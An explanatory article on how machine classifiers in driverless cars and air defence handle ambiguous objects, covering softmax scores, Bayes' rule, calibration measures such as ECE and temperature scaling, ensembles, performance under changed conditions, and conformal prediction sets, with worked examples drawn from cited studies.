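# Plausibility checks and alternative hypotheses in machine classification of ambiguous objects

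## How a machine classifier chooses a label, and where ambiguity enters

Machine classification uses software to sort the objects a sensor detects into categories, or classes. A driverless car sorts the things around it into classes such as vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. An air defence system sorts radar contacts into airliners, friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft and missiles. Both have to act within seconds, often on ambiguous data, meaning data that fit more than one class. Each supposition about what the object might be, such as "it is a pedestrian", is a hypothesis.

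A system can cope with ambiguity by keeping several hypotheses open. It can also run a plausibility check, which tests a proposed label against something the classifier did not use to produce it, such as the laws of motion, a map or a flight plan. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) defines plausibility as how closely a neural network's outputs agree with established knowledge or expected behaviour.

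### From sensor to action

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide a driverless car's software into sensing, perception and control. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with types and positions. Control plans the car's movements from that list. The *Perception component reference implementation design* for version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, sets out the steps between the raw data and the list.

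Suppose a car's laser pulses bounce off something ahead and return as a small cluster of points. A detector, usually a neural network, finds the cluster and outputs a position, a shape and a class. A tracker matches this detection with earlier ones, gives the object an identity number and estimates its velocity. The record of one object across successive observations is called a track. A prediction module extends the track into one or more future paths, and the planner picks a speed and a course that stay clear of them. By default the tracker publishes its results ten times a second, so the car repeats these steps many times before it reaches the object.

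Much of the label's effect comes at the prediction step. An older version of Autoware's *map_based_prediction* module predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the lane they occupy, and that people will move straight ahead. Near a crosswalk, it also predicts a path to the other side for people. Two objects with the same position and speed can therefore have different predicted paths because their labels differ. Autoware's planner also receives the obstacle points with no class attached, so the car can still detect a mislabeled object, but it may be wrong about where that object will be two seconds later.

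### Scores and the top class

Inside the detector, the class begins as a set of numbers. The network's last layer produces one raw score, z, for each of n classes, and the softmax function commonly turns these into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. (Some detectors score each class separately, in which case the sum can differ from 1.) Take an object on a dark road, far enough ahead that the sensors return only a blurred shape:

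| Class | Raw score z | exp(z) | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1.93 | 6.89 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle | 1.14 | 3.13 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian | 0.41 | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| Harmless debris | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The usual next step is to keep the class with the highest score and drop the rest. This is common enough that MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming environment, supplies a function for it. In this example, the function would return "vehicle".

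If the scores are accurate, each label's chance of being right equals its score, so "vehicle," at 0.55, is the best single guess. It is still wrong 45% of the time. Out of a hundred objects with these scores, 25 would be bicycles and 12 would be pedestrians. Assuming the bicycles have riders, the car would be approaching a person without a vehicle body to protect them in more than a third of cases.

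The label "vehicle" leaves out all of this, and the car would get the same label from scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Passing the winning score to the planner along with the label helps, but not enough, because "vehicle, 0.55" doesn't show whether the other 0.45 is mostly debris, which the car could drive over, or mostly pedestrians.

The hardware does not force this loss. One automotive radar, whose output format appears in *ContinentalArs548Object* from ROS (a widely used robotics software framework), reports a score from 0 to 100 for each of eight classes, including "unknown". According to Autoware's *Perception*, the message sent to the planner has fields for a list of classes with their probabilities and for a separate probability that the object exists. However, the sender may not fill these fields, and the receiver may not read them. The description of the older Autoware prediction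 module calls for a label but does not mention class probabilities. ROS's *Classification*, a general-purpose message format, lets the sender omit classes below a threshold the sender chooses. In the dark-road example, a threshold of 0.15 would remove "pedestrian" from the list.

### What the discarded scores are worth

*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that in recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft, the top class changed for 2.1% of road users while they were under observation. One nearby car was relabeled a "pedestrian" in the middle of an intersection. The team then released 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the classifier's unfiltered scores. On a test set from the same region, that classifier's top label was right 96.8% of the time, and the true class was among its top three 99.2% of the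 time. So when the top label was wrong, the true class ranked second or third in about three quarters of cases.

The team also built two versions of a program that forecasts where road users will go, one using the full list of class scores and the other using only the top class. Over three seconds in the Tokyo scenes, the full list reduced the average position error slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65 metres. The improvement was clearer in the probability given to the path the road user actually took, which was significantly higher with the full list. On the Lyft data, the two versions performed about equally, as one would expect, because the top class nearly always had a score close to 1 and the other scores added little information.

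In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) write that most autonomous vehicles still operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive. They tested the 2021 forecaster in simulated driving against a closely related one that takes no class probabilities. With plans reaching eight seconds ahead, the class-aware forecaster earned an overall driving score of 0.79 and the other earned 0.55. This is limited support for keeping class scores, because the simulated scenes contained no class probabilities for the forecaster to use, and a crude baseline that assumed constant velocity for everyone scored 0.72. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-shaped uncertainty in the forecasts. Training with class scores may have contributed to that, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

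Systems can pass more than a label to later stages in several ways. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes systems that pass the network's internal features straight to the predictor, systems that bypass error-prone stages such as tracking, and systems that pass on explicit probabilities. Some companies already use more than a label. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design in which the component that fuses sensor data outputs objects, their attributes and "rich embeddings", learned numerical descriptions that can hold detail no label expresses.

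### Bayes' rule

A class score is a belief after seeing the data, and it depends on more than the data. Bayes' rule gives the exact dependence. For two hypotheses A and B and an observation E, its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B given the observation. The first ratio on the right compares the base rates, or how common each class is before the observation is considered. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under A as under B.

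Suppose a car on a country road at night meets one pedestrian for every twenty vehicles. Its radar picks up a narrow, slow-moving echo of a kind that 60% of pedestrians produce but only 6% of vehicles do. The likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of a pedestrian, so the odds of a pedestrian become 1/20 × 10 = 1/2. If those are the only two possibilities, the probability of a pedestrian is one in three. "Vehicle" is still the more probable label, even though the echo is strong evidence for a pedestrian, because pedestrians are rare on that road. Outside a concert hall at closing time, with one pedestrian for every two vehicles, the same echo would give odds of five to one for a pedestrian.

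Softmax scores have the same structure. The ratio between two of them is the exponential of the difference between their raw scores, so the network in effect outputs odds that already include the base rates of its training data. If a network was trained on daytime city traffic, its scores on the dark road still reflect that mix of road users, whether or not the mix there is similar.

### Three causes of doubt

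Poor data is one cause of uncertainty. Fog, darkness, distance and obstruction all reduce what reaches the sensor. *SUPER-AD* (2025), a planning method that accounts for class uncertainty when choosing a path, attributes that uncertainty to factors such as sensor noise and occlusion. Processing can coarsen the data further. Autoware's main lidar detector groups its points into cells 0.32 metres wide, so a person seen from the front fills only one or two of them. An optional short-range detector halves the cell size to find small objects better. Uncertainty from poor data tends to shrink as the car gets closer.

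Classes can be hard to separate when they look alike to the sensor. The Tokyo classifier made most of its mistakes between intuitively similar classes, such as bicycles and motorcycles. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* runs separate motion models for passenger cars and large vehicles in parallel on the same object because the two classes are hard to tell apart. It does the same for pedestrians and bicycles. More data of the same sort will not separate such pairs if the sensor does not measure the feature that distinguishes them. A different sensor or a few seconds of watching how the object moves might separate them.

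Ambiguity also enters when a system meets a kind of object it was never trained to recognize. *PriorMotion* (2025), which predicts motion without assigning classes, argues that the usual chain of detection, tracking and prediction copes badly with the inexhaustible variety of road users. Softmax makes this worse because its scores must sum to 1 over the listed classes. If those are vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and debris, the scores for a runaway horse are divided among them, and one class can still get 0.95. Poor data and look-alike classes usually flatten the scores, but an unfamiliar object may not produce even that warning. Many label lists include a catch-all, such as "unknown" among the twelve labels in ROS's *ObjectClassification*, but it helps only if the classifier assigns unfamiliar objects to it.

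The dark-road scores could come from a car too far away to resolve, a covered cargo bicycle that resembles a small car from behind, or the horse. The four scores would not distinguish these cases, although the sensible response depends on which it is. Getting closer will probably help identify a distant car but may not help with the horse.

### False alarms, misses and what they cost

A false alarm is a report of a hazard or threat that is absent, and a miss is a failure to report one that is present. Any system that reports a hazard when a score passes some threshold trades one error against the other. On the dark road, a threshold of 0.20 for reporting a pedestrian produces no report, so over a hundred such objects the system misses all 12 pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 catches all 12 but produces 88 false alarms.

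Thresholds like this are ordinary settings in real systems. Autoware's main lidar detector keeps objects that score at least 0.35, while one of its camera-only detectors keeps those that score at least 0.2. The two networks produce their scores differently, so the detector with the lower threshold is not necessarily more sensitive. Autoware's design calls for a high threshold on camera-only detection to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

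Plausibility checks also handle the two errors unequally. Keser points out that a checker placed after the detector runs only when the detector outputs something. It can reject a false alarm, but it cannot examine an object the detector missed.

Choosing the top class minimises the number of wrong labels, but on the road some wrong labels do more harm than others. Braking for debris jolts the passengers and may lead to a collision from behind, while failing to recognise a person can kill, as happened in 2018 when an Uber test car failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly. When the label is uncertain, a car can also hedge with little disruption by slowing down slightly and looking again.

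Air defence has less room for that. A false alarm can mean firing on an airliner or a friendly aircraft, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A miss can mean that a missile reaches the people the battery protects. Waiting also carries risk, and a shootdown cannot be undone. An operator who sees only "missile" on the screen cannot tell whether the classifier rated "friendly aircraft" almost as likely or much less likely.

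Still, much ambiguity is harmless. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the driving plan. If the object on the dark road were known to be either a car or a van travelling in its lane, the car behind would keep about the same distance in both cases. If the object could be either debris or a pedestrian, which one it is would determine whether the car behind has to stop.

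## Confidence scores and their calibration

The sums for the dark road assumed that a score of 0.55 means a 55% chance of being right. A classifier whose scores behave this way is calibrated. Of all the labels it gives with a score of 0.8, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other score:

P(label is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Neural networks often fail this test. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average score was close to its accuracy. The newer network got more labels right, but its average score was well above its accuracy.

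### Why a wrong label can score near 1

Training explains much of this overconfidence. For each training example, the usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the network's score for the true class. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.9, 0.010 for 0.99 and 0.001 for 0.999. Once the network labels nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing these scores closer to 1, which means widening the gaps between the raw scores. With two classes, a score of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.2, and 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9.

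A network that has learned to produce wide gaps between class scores also produces them for new objects, including those it misclassifies. A covered cargo bicycle with enough features that favour "vehicle" over the other classes can be labelled "vehicle, 0.99". Training does not compare that 0.99 with how often such labels are correct on new data.

In one training run, Guo and colleagues saw a network's error rate on test images fall from 29% to 27% while the average penalty on its probabilities for the same images got worse. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, though the team did not claim to have shown the cause. However, in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point to later theoretical results in which calibration does not steadily worsen as a model gains parameters.

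### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows which confidence scores are too high or too low. Test labels are sorted into bins by score, and the diagram plots the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate scores that are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

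ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of labels in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share that are right and confₘ is the average score. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 objects:

| Score range | Labels | Average score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
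| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.090** |

Most of the error comes from the top bin. Its 700 labels have an average score of 0.95, so about 35 should be wrong, but 105 are.

*V-ECE* (2026) points out that the single number does not show whether the confidence scores are too high or too low. It also changes with the choice of bins, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low within a wide bin.

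Measuring the calibration of object detectors also requires a rule for what counts as a correct detection. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das et al., 2026) requires the right class and a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes. Under either rule, ECE covers only the detections that the network outputs, so a pedestrian it never detects adds nothing to the error.

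### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the scores and one below 1 sharpens them. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 1:

| Class | Raw score | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
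| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

To find T, engineers leave the network unchanged, run it on labelled examples not used in training, and choose the value that minimises the average of −ln p. Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way on the 110-layer network. The calculation is easy, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that the network may make no mistakes on a small calibration set. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which turns every top score into 1. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this.

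Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so if the object in the table is really a bicycle, the label is wrong at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the raw scores that never changes the top label. More flexible adjustments can change it, but they have more parameters to fit. One of them, matrix scaling, raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

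Calibration can still change what a car does, because many decisions depend on thresholds. The adjustment can be made without the raw scores, by raising each confidence score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, the dark-road scores of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 become 0.40, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.15. A sender that drops classes below 0.15 would drop "pedestrian" before the adjustment but keep it afterwards.

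### Ambiguous data and gaps in the model's knowledge

Even a calibrated classifier can give a score of 0.5 because of poor data, look-alike classes or unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual division of such uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, and epistemic, which comes from limited knowledge of how to predict it. On the dark road, a blurred shape causes mostly aleatoric uncertainty, and a runaway horse causes mostly epistemic uncertainty.

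An ensemble can help distinguish uncertainty that networks share from disagreement between them. It consists of several networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points, and its output is the average of their scores. Suppose three networks each estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian, when the only alternative is a vehicle. The average is 0.5 if all three give 0.5, but also if they give 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, so the average alone doesn't show whether the networks agree.

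Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, brings it out. For a probability p it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at 0.5, about 0.29 bits at 0.95 or 0.05, and 0 when the answer is certain. The disagreement between members is the entropy of their average score minus the average of their own entropies:

| Members' scores | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
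|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 1 | (0.29 + 1 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.52 | 0.48 |

Scores of 0.5 from all three members indicate that the data do not settle the question, so the car needs another sensor or a closer view. If the members instead output 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, at least two have learned rules that conflict on this object. The recording is worth labelling and adding to the training data, but that does not help the car on the road, which should treat all three scores as unreliable and plan for either class. A second sensor may also help, especially if a separately trained classifier processes its data.

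Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all three score the horse as "vehicle, 0.95", the disagreement is zero even though all three are wrong.

### Calibration under changed conditions

A temperature fitted on clear days applies the same correction in fog, and this can fail badly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the worst quarter of these conditions, ECE was at least 0.164 for a plain network, 0.129 with temperature scaling and 0.053 for an ensemble of ten networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit but still need about five times the computing of one, which matters for a car that repeats its calculations ten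 times a second.

Artificial distortions may not resemble real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, none of which was driving. They tested the models on real changes, including new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles again improved calibration on both familiar and changed data. For single models, including a few images unrelated to the task when fitting the correction helped most. However, methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it on familiar data.

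Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime road images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives results for three of the detectors. Mean average precision (mAP) ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | mAP, clear | mAP, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
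| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

DETR's confidence scores were unreliable in daylight and worse at night. Its daytime mAP was also very low, so the shared training settings may have suited it badly, and the result may be weak evidence about its design. The bad-weather images also came from a different dataset, so weather was not the only change.

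YOLO11m's calibration error stayed tiny at night, while its mAP fell by more than half. The share of its "person" detections that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%, but the share of people it found dropped from 55% to 36%. Its confidence scores remained accurate for the people it detected but did not reflect the increase in missed people.

Scores can also be too low in bad weather. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each box from a YOLO detector contains a real object. On validation images from the driving dataset used to fit it, ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. That figure probably overstates how well calibrated the model is, since the detector produces about 150 candidate boxes per image and most of them are easy to dismiss. In fog, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability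 of about 9% contained real objects, so a system using those estimates would discard objects it ought to keep.

The same team used clear-day images to set a score threshold meant to miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with that threshold. Lowering it brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For 11% to 18% of objects, the detector produced no matching box, so adjusting the scores cannot recover them.

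A survey of detectors in new settings, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), likewise reports errors in both directions, which can vary with the object's class and size, so a fixed correction, such as always lowering the scores in fog, is unsafe. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead adjust the temperature for each object, based on how closely the detector's internal features for that object resemble those for objects it identified correctly in training. They report better calibration than with standard methods on both familiar and changed data, for a camera-based and a lidar-based detector.

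The safety standard UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles mentions the need for calibration. However, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* that guaranteed error bounds are hard to obtain because nobody knows the full distribution of real driving data.

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, have the same difficulty. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4 percentage points for a model with no task-specific training, ranging from 1.6 on a set of everyday objects to 9.1 on satellite images. Tuning can lower ECE. On four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks, the method in *M-PFT* (2026) reduced the average from 3.9 points without tuning to 2.0.

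Step-by-step reasoning before answering often worsens a model's calibration. In one test in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's top probability from 0.047 to 0.200. With reasoning switched on, the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer was usually better calibrated than the top probability.

The most extreme failure is in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which trained a small classifier to judge from a video model's internal state whether the model had seen enough footage to answer a question. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, it was right 14% of the time with its original threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for the new data. These two figures add up to about 100%, so the new threshold may have done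 little more than switch the classifier from one constant answer to the other.

### Rare classes

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still fail to tell classes apart. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A classifier that always answers "cat, 0.7" has an ECE of zero on this set but misclassifies both dogs and the toad.

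A classifier that does use all its classes can hide a similar problem. Suppose one gives 1,000 labels, all with a score of 0.90:

| Label | Number | Right | Share right | Gap from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 950 | 874 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian | 50 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |

The overall ECE is zero, yet nearly half of the "pedestrian" labels are wrong. Averaging the calibration errors of the two labels gives 0.20. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a variant that gives more weight to the worst classes, which here equals (0.02² + 0.38²) / (0.02 + 0.38) = 0.36.

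ECE also excludes every score except the highest, as *Socrates Loss* (2026) notes. On the dark road, it would include the 0.55 for "vehicle" but not the 0.12 for "pedestrian". ECE could be zero even if 30% of such objects were pedestrians. A car that relies on the lower scores also needs a test of those scores for each class.

Confidence scores tend to be less well calibrated for rare classes. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that miscalibration grows as the classes become more unequal in size. Among the bird-sound classifiers in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025), two were especially prone to overconfidence on rare species, while two others showed little of it. In the medical classifiers of *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), giving the rare class more weight in training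 reduced that class's error but moved some of it to the common class.

Driving datasets contain far more objects of some classes than others. The clear-weather training images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 139,549 cars, 16,784 people and 2,732 buses. At night, the share of YOLO11m's "truck" detections that were right fell from 67% to 13%, while its overall ECE improved slightly. The truck scores may still have been well calibrated if the wrong detections had suitably low scores, but an ECE calculated over all classes cannot show whether they were. A separate ECE for trucks would not settle this either, because the night images contain only 22 trucks.

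## Returning several labels, a broader label or no label

Calibration makes scores more accurate, but a classifier's best guess may still be uncertain, such as "vehicle, 0.55". Instead of that guess, the classifier can return a prediction set, a list of classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. It can also return a broader class with a higher score, such as "road user", or abstain, which means giving no label.

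### Split conformal prediction

The best-known way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to get uncertainty estimates from a model that already predicts well. The split version leaves the trained network unchanged and needs only labelled examples that the network did not see in training. It has four steps:

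1. Run the network on n of these held-out examples.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score of 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence score for the true class. A high value means that the network rated the truth as unlikely.
3. Pick an error target α, such as 5%. The cut-off is the kth smallest nonconformity score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new object, work out 1 − p for every class and keep the classes at or below the cut-off.

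With 99 examples and a 5% target, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.90. A class then needs a confidence score of at least 0.10 to enter the set, and the object on the dark road gets three labels:

| Class | Confidence score | 1 − p | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
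| Harmless debris | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

A car in daylight with scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would get "vehicle" alone.

### What the guarantee means

The method guarantees that

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof starts by ranking the new object's nonconformity score for its true class among the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new object comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 95 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true class. The proof does not require the network to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated. A poor network gets the same coverage (the share of sets that contain the true class), but its sets are larger.

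The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new object is equally probable. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this, but it fails if the held-out examples come from clear days and the new object appears in fog. Video is also a problem, because a hundred successive frames of one parked van are closer to one example than to a hundred. Without exchangeability, the promised rate may not hold, much as the clear-day threshold that Taylor and colleagues set missed too many objects at night.

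Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% coverage is an average over objects. The scores of the three classes in the dark-road set sum to 0.92, so if those scores are accurate, sets like this one miss the true class 8% of the time. Sets for easier objects include the true class more than 95% of the time, which brings the average up to 95%.

The 95% is also an average over possible held-out samples. A system has only one such sample, and an unlucky one gives a cut-off that is too low. With 99 held-out examples and a 5% error target, nine cut-offs in ten have long-run coverage between 91% and 98%. With 999 examples, the range narrows to roughly 94% to 96%.

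### A test with few images

The method can work with little data. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, used single frames from aerial videos of seven kinds of event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. The study used 386 images for training, 261 for setting the cut-off and 112 for testing, and repeated the process 50 times with different splits. Because it had so few images, it retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on large photograph collections.

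It compared three nonconformity scores. One was 1 − p. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead rank the classes from most to least probable and give each class the running total of the confidence scores down to it. On the dark road these totals are 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The regularized version, RAPS, adds a penalty for low-ranked classes to keep sets small. The smallest network, MobileNet, gave these averages:

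| Score | Coverage, 80% target | Labels per set | Coverage, 90% target | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 81% | 1.14 | 91% | 1.75 |
| APS | 92% | 1.86 | 95% | 2.48 |
| RAPS | 92% | 1.91 | 95% | 2.59 |

For comparison, sets filled at random would need an average of 5.6 of the seven classes to reach 80% coverage. The simplest score came closest to its coverage targets and produced the smallest sets, but its coverage fell to 83% in its worst trial at the 90% target. Coverage varied between trials with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce with this many images.

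The label sets also made sense to a human. A clear picture of a fire got one label, while a picture of a collision in fiery light got both "fire" and "traffic collision".

Temperature scaling barely changed coverage, and its effect on set size depended on the network. For MobileNet, the best-fitting temperature was below 1 and the sets shrank slightly. For ResNet, a much larger network, the best-fitting temperature was above 1, and the average APS set at the 90% target grew from 2.29 to 2.50 labels.

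### Rare classes

A system can meet its coverage target while failing completely on one class. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, write overall coverage as a weighted sum:

overall coverage = Σ (base rate of class) × (coverage of class)

If pedestrians are 2% of objects, a system that leaves "pedestrian" out of every pedestrian's label set can still have a coverage of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 98%, which is above a 95% target.

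The direct remedy is to find a separate cut-off for each class, using only that class's held-out examples, so that each class has its own guarantee. For k to be no larger than n, a 5% target requires at least 19 examples of the class, and a 1% target requires 99. A class with fewer examples must be included in every set. If pedestrians are 2% of objects, finding 99 of them takes about 5,000 labelled objects. The 22 trucks in the night images of Mahin and colleagues would be just enough for a 5% target, but the cut-off would be the worst score among them, so one unusual truck would determine it.

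This problem is harder in air defence. A battery may track thousands of airliners and never see a hostile missile, so its missile examples have to come from tests, simulations or earlier wars. These examples may not be exchangeable with the next real missile, especially if the enemy has changed its tactics.

Separate cut-offs can also make sets enormous. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested them on Pl@ntNet, a collection of plant photographs in which the commonest of 330 species appears 100 times as often as the rarest, and on 857 classes from the wildlife collection iNaturalist. The table gives the average number of labels per set:

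| Method | Pl@ntNet, 95% target | iNaturalist, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all classes | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| A cut-off for each class | 263.4 | 206.4 |
| Equal-weight average | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Equal-weight average, adjusted scores | 4.4 | 7.5 |

The last two rows show the team's compromise, which guarantees the average coverage across classes, with every class counting equally. It gives each held-out example of a rare class more weight when finding the cut-off. The adjusted scores divide each confidence score by the class's base rate. By Bayes' rule, the result is proportional to the probability of the observation under that class, so a class is no longer included in the set merely because it is common. If vehicles are 70% of objects and pedestrians 5%, the dark-road scores of 0.55 and 0.12 become 0.79 and 2.4, and "pedestrian" now ranks above "vehicle".

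Average coverage across classes can still be high when coverage is low for a class where errors are dangerous. With four classes, 80% coverage for pedestrians and 100% for the other three gives an average of 95%. The method can give chosen classes extra weight, which the team tested by counting the 33 rarest plant species ten times as much as the others. Under this weighting, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target had an average coverage of only 66%, although its overall coverage was 90%. The weighted method's average was 90%.

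A car that sorts objects into about ten classes can probably use a separate cut-off for each class, provided someone collects enough examples of the rare classes. This is harder for a plant identifier with 330 classes.

### Hard objects and changed conditions

Coverage can also be uneven within a class. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that has memorized 90% of the cases it receives. It can reach 90% coverage by covering those cases and failing on all the others.

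Their method adds a second model, the audit model, which estimates the chance that the classifier's top label is right. It needs a modest number of labelled examples from the new conditions, half to train the audit model and half to set the cut-off. In one version, the audit model's estimate replaces the top score, and the other classes share the remaining probability in proportion to how often each was correct when the classifier wrongly chose that label. Suppose the audit model gives "vehicle" 0.30 on the dark road, and past errors of this kind were 50% bicycles, 30% pedestrians and 20% debris. The new scores are 0.30 for vehicle, 0.35 for bicycle, 0.21 for pedestrian and 0.14 for debris. With a cut-off of 0.90, all four classes would enter the set.

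The team tested this on artificial data with five classes, in which a tenth of the new objects had labels that were inherently harder to predict. "Hard" objects are those for which the original classifier had at most a 50% chance of being right. With 2,000 labelled examples and a 90% target, the results were:

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage, hard | Labels per set, hard | Labels per set, easy |
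|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 90.0% | 46.5% | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Retrained classifier | 90.1% | 69.7% | 2.71 | 2.16 |
| Audited | 90.2% | 86.8% | 4.00 | 1.26 |

All three methods met the overall target, but ordinary conformal prediction missed the true label for more than half of the hard objects, while giving them small sets that suggested little doubt. The audited sets missed it much less often, but for hard objects they included four of the five labels, and four labels picked at random would include the true one 80% of the time. These sets are therefore useful mainly as a warning that an object is hard to classify.

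Photographs gave a similar result. The team used images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and a tenth of the images had badly distorted contrast. On the least reliable group, auditing raised coverage from 46% to 89%, with sets averaging 8.3 labels. On tumour images, a tenth of them from a second hospital, auditing also improved coverage where the classifier was unreliable, and the sets stayed about as small as the ordinary ones.

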